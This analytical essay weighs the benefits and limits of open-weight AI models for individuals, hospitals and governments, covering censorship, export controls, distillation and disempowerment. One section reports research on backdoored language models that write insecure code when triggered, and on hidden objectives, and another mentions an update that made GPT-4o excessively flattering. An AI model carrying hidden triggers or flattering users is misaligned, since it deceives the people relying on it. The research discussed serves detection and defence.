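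His case depends on small models being good enough. His example is Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that runs at a useful speed on a recent MacBook Pro. Artificial Analysis rates it at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong closed model from September 2025. This rating may overstate its ability, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Still, a laptop that can do most of what a leading paid service did a year earlier is enough for a lot of ordinary work.

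The argument is weakest where it assumes that only Colin could offer the Colin model. An employer has years of his emails, reports and edits, and could train a model on them without asking him. Someone could also collect the personal model's outputs and train a copy on those. Raffel says that owners would need protection against theft, but the greater threat may be an employer who legally owns the material. A worker's ability to keep a personal model exclusive would then depend more on employment and data law than on open weights.

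Raffel also acknowledges that users of open models have to choose among many models, compressed versions and programs, while a closed service offers a chat box. He wants public funding for open models because he fears companies will stop giving away such expensive work.

Small models give users most of the powers in the table. A person with a good laptop gets privacy, a fixed version and the ability to modify the model, in exchange for weaker performance. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, similarly writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) that models on users' own devices could slow the loss of autonomy and privacy.

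### The retirement of GPT-4o

The users who made OpenAI restore GPT-4o in August 2025 kept it for six months. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that share could have been several hundred thousand people.

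In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the first round of protest. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice did much to turn individual complaints into a collective demand for rights. Many users might have accepted GPT-5 more calmly if OpenAI had offered it alongside GPT-4o.

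Without the weights, users had few options after February. They could ask a newer model to imitate GPT-4o's manner, or fine-tune an open model on their saved conversations. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style well but gained little of its knowledge or ability. Such a model might satisfy someone who missed GPT-4o's tone, but it would be a poor replacement for someone who relied on its work.

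If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, even people who could never run the model themselves could have kept using it. Ten thousand former users paying $20 a month each would provide $200,000 a month, enough to rent three eight-chip servers at November's price. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, but if GPT-4o needs no more hardware than K3, a small company could have kept it running for a group that OpenAI considered too small to serve. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This promise prevents the permanent loss of those models but does not let anyone use them.

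A fixed version also keeps its faults. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times under the same name, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Several families have sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to suicides. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could not have undone the flattering update for people who preferred it, or retired the model for anyone it was harming. The case shows that some users value a fixed version very highly, but keeping one may not always be good for them.

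### Relying on a host

Someone who uses a large open model through a host gives up some of these powers. For instance, K3 can take in a million tokens of text at once, but the host Featherless limits it to about a quarter of that on its developer plan and offers the full amount only on dedicated machines. Featherless also promises not to log what customers write, but they have to trust it to keep that promise.

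A customer who dislikes a host's context limit or logging policy can still take the same model to another host. Switching gets harder when a model is old and few people want it, because hosts have little reason to keep 1.4 terabytes of expensive memory occupied for a handful of customers. A user who depends on one version therefore has good reason to keep a copy of the files. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, and the user can pay for the chips later if every host drops the model.

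### Owning a model that never changes

A model that worked well in July will do the same work just as well in two years, which may be all that matters to a clinic that summarises routine notes. But if developers stopped publishing weights and closed models kept improving, the last open model would fall further behind them. The lag, which Epoch AI measured at four months, would grow to 28 months after two years. The model would also lack information about recent laws, drugs and software unless its owner supplied it.

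Open weights also weaken security, because attackers can download the same files and practise on an exact copy until they find text that makes the model misbehave, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. The provider of a closed model can respond by retraining it or adding a filter, whereas the owner of an open one has to find and install a fix alone. The weakness matters little for a model that only summarises text for a doctor to check, but much more for one that can send emails or spend money.

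New open models depend on somebody paying for them. Artzi compares them with open-source software, which volunteers can improve with little more than their own time. Training a model also takes large amounts of hardware and energy. He adds that if open developers have been distilling closed models, they have relied partly on the closed companies' spending. A user who owns the weights is therefore guaranteed to keep the current model but has no right to later ones.

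### Censorship in downloaded models

Downloading a model does not remove the opinions its developer trained into it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models on its own servers, where the company could not filter the answers. The models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models tested. How much a model censors can also depend on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in English, Spanish and Arabic.

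Western models have political leanings as well. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, David Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 open and closed conversational models, and most models scored left of centre. He also showed that fine-tuning on a modest amount of political text could move a model towards a chosen position.

The best-known attempt to remove censorship is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used these topics to collect 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained the model to give informative answers. It then tested the new version on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the censorship was gone and that the model's mathematical and reasoning ability had hardly changed.

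In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, independent researchers Rager and colleagues (2025) tested that result with a program they built to search for subjects a model refuses to discuss. A version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights passed at full precision, but refusals in line with the Chinese government's position returned in a compressed copy. Retraining had apparently suppressed the behaviour without fully removing it. This is a serious problem for small users, because compression lets them run a model on hardware they can afford.

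Retraining therefore seems to remove most of the censorship that people know to look for, at a cost a company can afford. But whoever retrains the model also chooses its new answers, and most users of R1 1776 have to trust Perplexity's choices much as they would otherwise have trusted DeepSeek's.

### Loyalties that nobody can find

Perplexity knew roughly what to look for because Chinese censorship is well documented, but other biases appear where few people would think to check. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request mentioned nothing political, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A Tibetan engineer who tested the model only on neutral requests would not have found the problem. CrowdStrike suggested that it may have been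 a side effect of political training, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it.

A developer could also hide such behaviour on purpose. For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Fine-tuning a downloaded model for medical work may therefore not erase a hidden loyalty to a company or government.

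Having a model's weights improves the chances of finding a hidden objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer of a closed service would, and failed. The holder of an open-weight model usually has the weights but not the training data, because most developers keep that data private. The experiment does not show how well a team would do with the weights alone, and the teams also knew there was something to find.

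*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, for some simple kinds of model, a dishonest developer can plant a hidden trigger that no practical test will detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover models like K3, but it rules out any general guarantee that inspection will find such triggers.

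An owner who cannot find a hidden loyalty in a model can still limit the damage it could do. A model on a hospital server with no internet connection cannot send records to anyone, even if its developer trained it to do so. It could still write a slanted summary, and the hospital can best guard against that by comparing its answers with those of models from unrelated developers.

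## Self-hosting by governments and its dependence on foreign developers

A government that relies on foreign AI faces the same choices as a hospital, with the added danger that another state may order its supplier to stop serving it. Officials usually discuss this danger as a question of AI sovereignty. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a growing demand among countries for control over how they build, deploy and govern AI within their borders. The Washington think tank CNAS calls AI sovereignty an ill-defined term in *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Full control would be an impossible standard, since even the United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. A more useful definition is the ability to keep using, adapting and governing AI when a foreign company or state objects.

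A country needs five things for this, and open release supplies only the first.

| What the country needs | What a foreign company or state could do | When the country would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing to a copy the country already holds | Never, for that version |
| Chips | Block sales, spare parts and software updates, or end a rental | Immediately if rented, over several years if owned |
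| Energy | Cut off imported fuel or electricity | Within days or weeks, if the country depends on imports |
| Skills | Withdraw foreign engineers and support | When something breaks or needs changing |
| Future versions | Stop publishing them | Gradually, as other models improve |

Energy is a small problem for a country that only wants to run a model. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, draws about 14 kilowatts. Running it all year takes about 120 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, which is roughly what 35 European households use. Chips are a bigger problem, especially for a ministry that rents them from an American cloud company, because the US government can give orders to that company too.

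Brookings (2026) lists more layers, including minerals, networks and data. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others and spreads the risk across several suppliers and partners.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The ban covered foreign governments, companies and individuals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access*. Anthropic complied by cutting off every customer, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI developers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access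 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

The US government was worried about the models' hacking abilities, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). It lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and access began to return the next day, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was still unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. A foreign ministry that had lost access would have had little basis for predicting when its service would return.

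Suppose the ministry used Fable 5 to translate and summarise documents, and also had an open model such as GLM-5.1 installed on its own servers. The order would not have affected the open model, so the ministry could have kept working that night with somewhat worse output. Any version of that model it had fine-tuned on its own files would also have remained available. An American company with the same arrangement would have benefited just as much.

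The open model would have been only a partial replacement. Anthropic has never published Fable's weights, so a security agency that needed Fable's skill at finding software flaws would have had to do without it. A second order could also have affected an agency that rented its servers from an American cloud company. A ministry that had downloaded the open model but never tested it would have spent much of the nineteen days getting it to work.

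Customers also had fallbacks other than open weights. Anthropic's other models stayed online, according to AlternativeTo, and customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. Most of them probably lost a few weeks of slightly better results. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a cut-off does great damage, though it is good evidence of how fast one can happen and how many bystanders it can affect. An order covering every American model would be far more serious, because it would leave a foreign government with only its own copies and other countries' services.

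This was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana promoted its own new model as free from "the risk of export controls". Lawfare says that none of this was coincidence. However, models can't be trained overnight, so the US order can have changed only when these developers announced their models and how they marketed them.

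Four months earlier, in February, CNAS (2026) wrote that many countries building their own AI are doing so partly because they worry that the US government could change its rules, cut them off or exploit their reliance on American technology.

### What governments have built

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the US and China, one of the index's co-authors writes in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Some build computing centres or collect data. Those that produce models either train one from scratch or adapt one that someone else has published.

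Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the training data and code, so Apertus is open-source in the full sense. They trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The developers estimated that repeating the training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Renting those chips would cost about $18 million at $2 per chip per hour, Hyperstack's price for the broadly similar H100. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that.

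On general language tests, the 70-billion-weight version of Apertus averaged 67.5%, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had published over a year earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming than the best open models of its size. Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecom company, offered it to business customers from the start. A Swiss ministry can run Apertus, inspect how its developers made it and pay local researchers to improve it. But a ministry that only wants the most capable assistant it can host itself would do much better with a Chinese model. The small Qwen model that Raffel runs on his laptop is far stronger than Apertus. Even with Apertus, Switzerland still depends on Nvidia for chips.

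Adapting a published model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. In 2024 a public research institute in Greece made Meltemi by training Mistral 7B, a French model with 7 billion weights, on another 40 billion tokens of mostly Greek text. This raised the average score on a set of Greek tests from about 37% to 51%. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so Apertus, with ten times as many weights and 375 times as many tokens, needed nearly 4,000 times as much. The Greek institute later adapted Llama in a similar way. Neither adapted model was close to the frontier, but a country whose language the big developers neglect can get a large improvement for very little money.

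Singapore has used several foreign models. In December 2023 its government announced a S$70 million programme (about US$52 million) to develop models for South-East Asian languages. The programme's team trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, but later adapted Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen. Indonesian companies have built their own model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION. Much less public evidence exists about how many people use these national models than about how well they perform.

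These projects show that a small, rich country can train a useful model and that a poorer country can adapt a foreign model, but not that either could keep up with frontier models without new foreign releases.

### The comparison with telecom equipment

Most of the strongest open models are now Chinese, so a government that adopts one to escape American control may become dependent on China instead. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes this case in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) by comparing open models with telecom equipment.

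Chinese state credit helped poorer countries buy networks from Huawei and ZTE that they could not otherwise have afforded. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in such credit to build a national network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded enormous contracts without competition and lost so much leverage that it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Rich countries have also found it hard to leave these suppliers. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Sharma points out that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of Chinese spies using a Huawei backdoor, and argues that Huawei's power came from being the supplier that everyone had to return to.

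A developer cannot switch off a model that a government has already downloaded. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its vendor for as long as it runs, while a copy of Qwen works without any help from Alibaba. Leaving is also easier, because a ministry can delete one model and install another without replacing physical equipment. Sharma accepts all this for the weights themselves, but her objection concerns the chips, the cloud services, the trained engineers and the next release.

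Sharma's evidence suggests that buyers of Chinese models may move to Chinese chips if developers tune the models for them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a system it called sovereign AI, which ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. DeepSeek has designed a data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it was released last spring. Buyers do not yet need Chinese chips, because moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days, according to Sharma, and Moonshot officially supports Nvidia hardware for K3.

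Governments could find it harder to leave a foreign developer over time, as their engineers' skills and their software come to depend on its models. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, though American companies run similar programmes. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. A country whose engineers know only Qwen, and whose agencies have built dozens of tools on it, would find it harder to switch than one that is just starting. Singapore's repeated changes of base model suggest that switching is still easy. Sharma agrees that the dependence is shallow today and says that the mixing of American and Chinese models is the thing to watch.

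Her strongest point is about future releases. A country that builds on Qwen needs Alibaba to publish better versions, just as countries that built on Llama needed Meta to. Customers of a closed American service also depend on their supplier for improvements, but they can lose access to the current model as well. A country that switches from such a service to a Chinese open model still depends on a foreign developer, but if it runs the model on its own chips, losing that developer's support would harm it over years rather than overnight. It gives up most of this advantage if it buys the model, chips and cloud as a package from one Chinese supplier.

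### Why companies give models away

Whether better open-weight models keep appearing depends on why companies publish them, given how expensive they are to make. In China, a shortage of chips is a large part of the reason. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks in late 2022: the US restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company with few chips has trouble serving millions of users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies will run the model on their own machines. He adds that DeepSeek's sudden fame showed other startups that open release could attract investors and staff.

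Alibaba has a more ordinary commercial reason. According to Sharma, it gives Qwen away to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of spending on infrastructure. Moonshot earns money by selling access to K3 itself and requiring large hosts to negotiate a contract. Its access revenue has reportedly tripled since the release.

The Chinese state benefits as well. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to optimise for. Webster adds that cheap open models threaten American companies' high prices, which may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent the chip controls.

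Few of these reasons for open release are permanent. Alibaba gains from releasing Qwen only while the model brings its cloud business more customers than it loses to competing hosts. A company that gets enough chips to serve everyone itself has less reason to let others host its models. Open release is also most attractive to a company that is behind, because few people would pay a high price for its second-best model. If Moonshot overtook Anthropic, it could charge what Anthropic charges and might well stop releasing the weights of its best models. Governments that hope open models will catch up with closed ones may therefore lose access to the best new models from these developers if that happens.

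Meta changed its approach to publishing its models in less than two years. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's closed system, as Meta's apps already relied on Apple's. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta introduced a new leading model, Muse Spark, and kept it closed. It still publishes smaller models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to one of them, Muse Glimmer, as an example of a model that runs on a personal device. A government that built on Llama, Meta's earlier open-weight models, still has the models it downloaded, but it now has to look to other developers for a stronger one.

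### How much open models owe to closed ones

Distillation makes it cheaper for a developer to catch up with a stronger model, and therefore to give the result away. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones.

DeepSeek tested how well this works in its 2025 paper on R1, using two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It trained one by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training program rewards the correct ones. It trained the other on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, many of which included the full reasoning. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the first averaged 47% and the second 73%. Imitation worked much better here than it did when Gudibande and colleagues imitated ChatGPT in 2023, probably because R1's examples showed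 how to reach an answer step by step. Closed providers now usually hide their models' full reasoning, partly to make it harder to copy.

DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. The White House made its accusation about K3 and Fable in July. The industry letter of that month replied that policymakers should not confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*.

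The release dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, withdrew it three days later and restored it on 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had less than three weeks to use the public version before announcing K3. It might have refined K3 with Fable's answers in that time, but it could hardly have built a model with 2.8 trillion weights from them. It had much longer to collect answers from older Claude models.

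If companies with closed models learned to block distillation completely, open models would probably fall further behind, though no published experiment shows by how much. A government that depends on Chinese releases may therefore also depend indirectly on American companies.

### American limits on Chinese models

The US government could also act against the models themselves. Officials considered the blacklist and liability rules in 2025 and again in 2026, and Sharma reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table". The restrictions Congress has passed, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, all concern the government's own purchases. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful, and Cheung and Wang say the US has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

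A foreign government that already has the files would lose nothing directly from an American ban, but it might lose hosts, because American cloud companies would drop the model. It might also have to find new versions elsewhere, since the main download site, Hugging Face, is an American company. Alibaba runs a Chinese alternative. The more serious risk is diplomatic. Malaysia withdrew its announcement without any American law against it, so a government that depends on the United States for trade or defence may not be able to freely use a file it is legally entitled to keep.

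### Beijing's undecided policy

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Webster warns against treating that statement as a final decision, since Xi called for security and control in the same speech.

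Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of K3 and earlier models, so officials must have judged the risk acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, and developers train some political discipline into the weights. He thinks officials are more likely to act when open models become good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models are restricted to domestic use.

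On 16 October the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the main points:

- The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology.
- They would not cover access to Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces.
- Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licences.
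- Exporters had to start registering some transfers at once, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

The draft would prohibit some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS responded that month with *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. The shift has since looked less dramatic. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account linked to state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly. It also reports that the draft rules offer automatic licences for open-source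 releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Still, the government could stop issuing licences automatically, and it would already know which companies to contact.

The draft also poses a problem for anyone who sees Chinese AI as a route to sovereignty. It puts conditions on transferring the technology itself but not on online services, so foreign governments would have the freest access to those services, the form of Chinese AI that Beijing could most easily switch off.

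### If the releases stop

A government with a good open model would keep some bargaining power even if no better open model were ever released. In the earlier example, leaving for an open model was worth 55 to the user, so a provider whose service was worth 100 could take at most 45. If releases stop and the closed service improves until it is worth 150, leaving is still worth 55, so the provider can take up to 95. The government still gets at least 55, but it cannot claim any of the improvement unless another provider competes for its business.

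Cheaper chips would raise that minimum. If the running cost fell from 15 to 5, leaving would be worth 65. Extra training would raise it too, and the Greek example suggests that a group of countries could afford to keep adapting the last good open model to their own languages and laws. But the minimum falls if the old model becomes less useful as the world changes. It may hardly fall for a tax office that sorts letters, but a two-year-old model could be worth almost nothing to an agency that defends networks against attackers with the newest AI.

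Competition between closed providers would then matter more. If American and Chinese companies both want a ministry's business, it can use each one's offer to bargain with the other and keep the old open model in reserve, which is close to what Brookings recommends. The ministry would have to buy the chips to run that model in advance, because if it waited for a cut-off, it might have to order them from the country that had cut it off.

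## Whether owning a model keeps people influential in an automated society

Raffel doubts that owning a model would protect anyone's job. A translator who runs an open-weight model on her own computer has little to fear from AI companies, but the agency that gives her work can run the same model.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have much of their influence because institutions could not run without them. Governments rely on taxes on labour, for example, and a government that wants to crush a protest needs soldiers and police who will obey. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government with autonomous weapons would have less reason to worry about such refusals. Officials can also check a government by delaying or leaking a bad order.

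Companies need people as customers as well as workers. Most people get their spending money from wages, so if AI takes over their work, they also lose influence as customers. Companies would then put more effort into what other companies, governments and owners of capital want to buy. Culture has also depended on people, because a song or an ideology spreads only if people pass it on. This gives some protection against ideas that ruin the people who hold them, but that protection weakens when AI systems write and circulate much of what people read.

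People can lose influence to automation without anyone planning it. A company replaces staff because its rivals have done so, and a ministry does it because the new system is faster and cheaper.

Open weights make it easier to leave an AI provider, but not to leave an employer, a state or a culture, and someone who leaves every AI provider still lives in an economy that runs on AI. Threatening to move to another employer gives a worker no leverage if every employer would rather use AI. Most people can't easily leave their country, and changing what one reads has little effect on a culture that everyone else shares.

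### The case for spreading AI widely

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that wide access to AI could help people keep their influence. The "curse" is that powerful actors with highly capable AI would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil-rich states neglect their citizens. Their solution depends on four premises:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they need them.
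2. Capable AI can spread widely enough for individuals and small firms to compete with large ones.
3. An AI trained closely on one person's judgement and aims will do work that depends on that person, who will earn the income from it.
4. People who earn income this way will stay useful to governments and companies, so power will stay dispersed.

Open weights support the second and third premises. Drago and Laine worry about a period in which an AI that can do a skilled job costs about $20,000 a year. A company would pay that to replace an employee, but few individuals could afford it. Drago and Laine expect competition from open models to keep this period short. A repair shop that runs an open model locally can also keep its records away from AI companies that might use them to compete with it.

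Besides access, they want stronger democratic institutions, and better defences against AI-enabled attacks so that governments have less reason to centralise the technology. They concede that tools for human workers help only temporarily.

### What oil states suggest

Writers in this debate often compare automated societies to oil states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off. But Saudis lack political power, since the country has no elected parliament. An automated state might likewise keep its people comfortable and ignore their opinions.

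Researchers disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing resource income did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

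Norway's experience supports the view in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices, police its streets and run its oil platforms. No state has ever been able to do without its people entirely, so history can't settle what such a state would do. The first premise is plausible as a claim about incentives, though good institutions can resist bad incentives for decades.

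### Unequal computing power

Drago and Laine compare open AI models to the personal computer, which gave individuals a tool that only large organisations could once afford. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI has moved in the opposite direction since developers found that more computing power makes models more capable. The leading systems keep getting bigger and run in ever larger data centres. Laptop models have also improved quickly, but a better laptop does little to close the gap between a person and an institution whose machines are improving too.

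Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, divide access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Open release makes a model available and can equalise quality among those who can run the best one, but how many agents someone can run depends on chips. They write that once the weights are public, computing power and engineering skill become the limits, and richer actors have more of both. They compare a person who can run many agents at once to someone directing a workforce.

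Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, but Chinese companies own just over 5% of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. A gaming computer has less computing power than one H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10% to 15%, which implies a world total equivalent to about 12 to 17 million H100s. Split equally among everyone on Earth, that would be one H100 for roughly every 450 to 700 people.

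These figures overstate the imbalance in one respect. OpenAI uses about half its computing power to serve around a billion users, so ordinary people already use much of it. But the company decides how to divide that power, and could put an enormous amount of it into one lawsuit or negotiation if the stakes were high enough.

Differences in model quality already affect negotiation outcomes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. In two of the market's four runs, the company randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

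The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two runs, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and a company negotiating for profit might exploit a weak agent much more.

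This is a good argument for open weights, because a public model nearly as strong as the best closed one would remove most of that disadvantage for anyone who could run it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users, even if unequal agents create new inequalities. An agent that ignores a shop's advertising and compares prices elsewhere helps its owner even if the shop has a thousand agents.

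### Cheap models and wages

Suppose an accountant earns $60,000 a year, and a closed AI service can now do her job equally well for $20,000. Her employer no longer has any reason to pay her more than $20,000 for the same work. Competition from open models then cuts the price of the AI to $2,000. She can now afford it herself, but so can every shopkeeper who used to pay for accounting, and the most she can charge for the same work also falls to $2,000.

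Price pressure therefore helps her as a customer but hurts her as a worker. She gains overall if she can combine the cheap AI with something other people lack, such as the trust of local businesses or an idea for a new company. Some people will do very well this way, and customers will gain from lower prices. But someone whose only asset is the ability to do a job that AI now does can't make up for losing that job by owning a copy of the AI.

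Drago and Laine hope that personal knowledge will keep people influential. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) doubts that local data matters much. A commenter added that most people have little useful data that they couldn't show to any model. The hope is more realistic for a business with twenty years of its own records than for an employee, whose work files usually belong to the employer.

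Greenblatt also doubts that better tools for human workers would keep people useful for longer. Companies already have huge incentives to build such tools, and faster progress on them may speed up the development of AI that needs no human help. Laine replied that people would at least have more power when full automation begins, and that the industry's focus on replacing people is partly cultural and could change. They disagree mostly about how much anyone can steer the technology, and neither offers much evidence on that.

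### An AI representative for every person

Greenblatt thinks open-source AI would struggle to compete with the big companies, and that forcing those companies to publish very capable models would be dangerous. He would rather give every person an AI representative, which would advise its owner and act on the owner's instructions. It would invest a nurse's savings as skilfully as a billionaire's, and warn her if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. He thinks that most of the problem would disappear if everyone had a competitive and loyal representative early enough. (Kulveit and colleagues had recommended something similar, which they called AI delegates.)

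His proposal doesn't require open weights, since companies could host the representatives and let outsiders customise them. But a company could change the loyalties of a representative it hosts. Holding the weights protects a person from that, but not from loyalties that the developer hid in the model before releasing it.

One commenter asked what a representative could do for a labourer whom robots outperform, since he has little to bargain with. This is a serious problem for anyone who has only labour to sell. Greenblatt claims that representatives would help people use the power they currently have, so the proposal works better for people with savings or property. In a democracy, it also helps everyone who has a vote.

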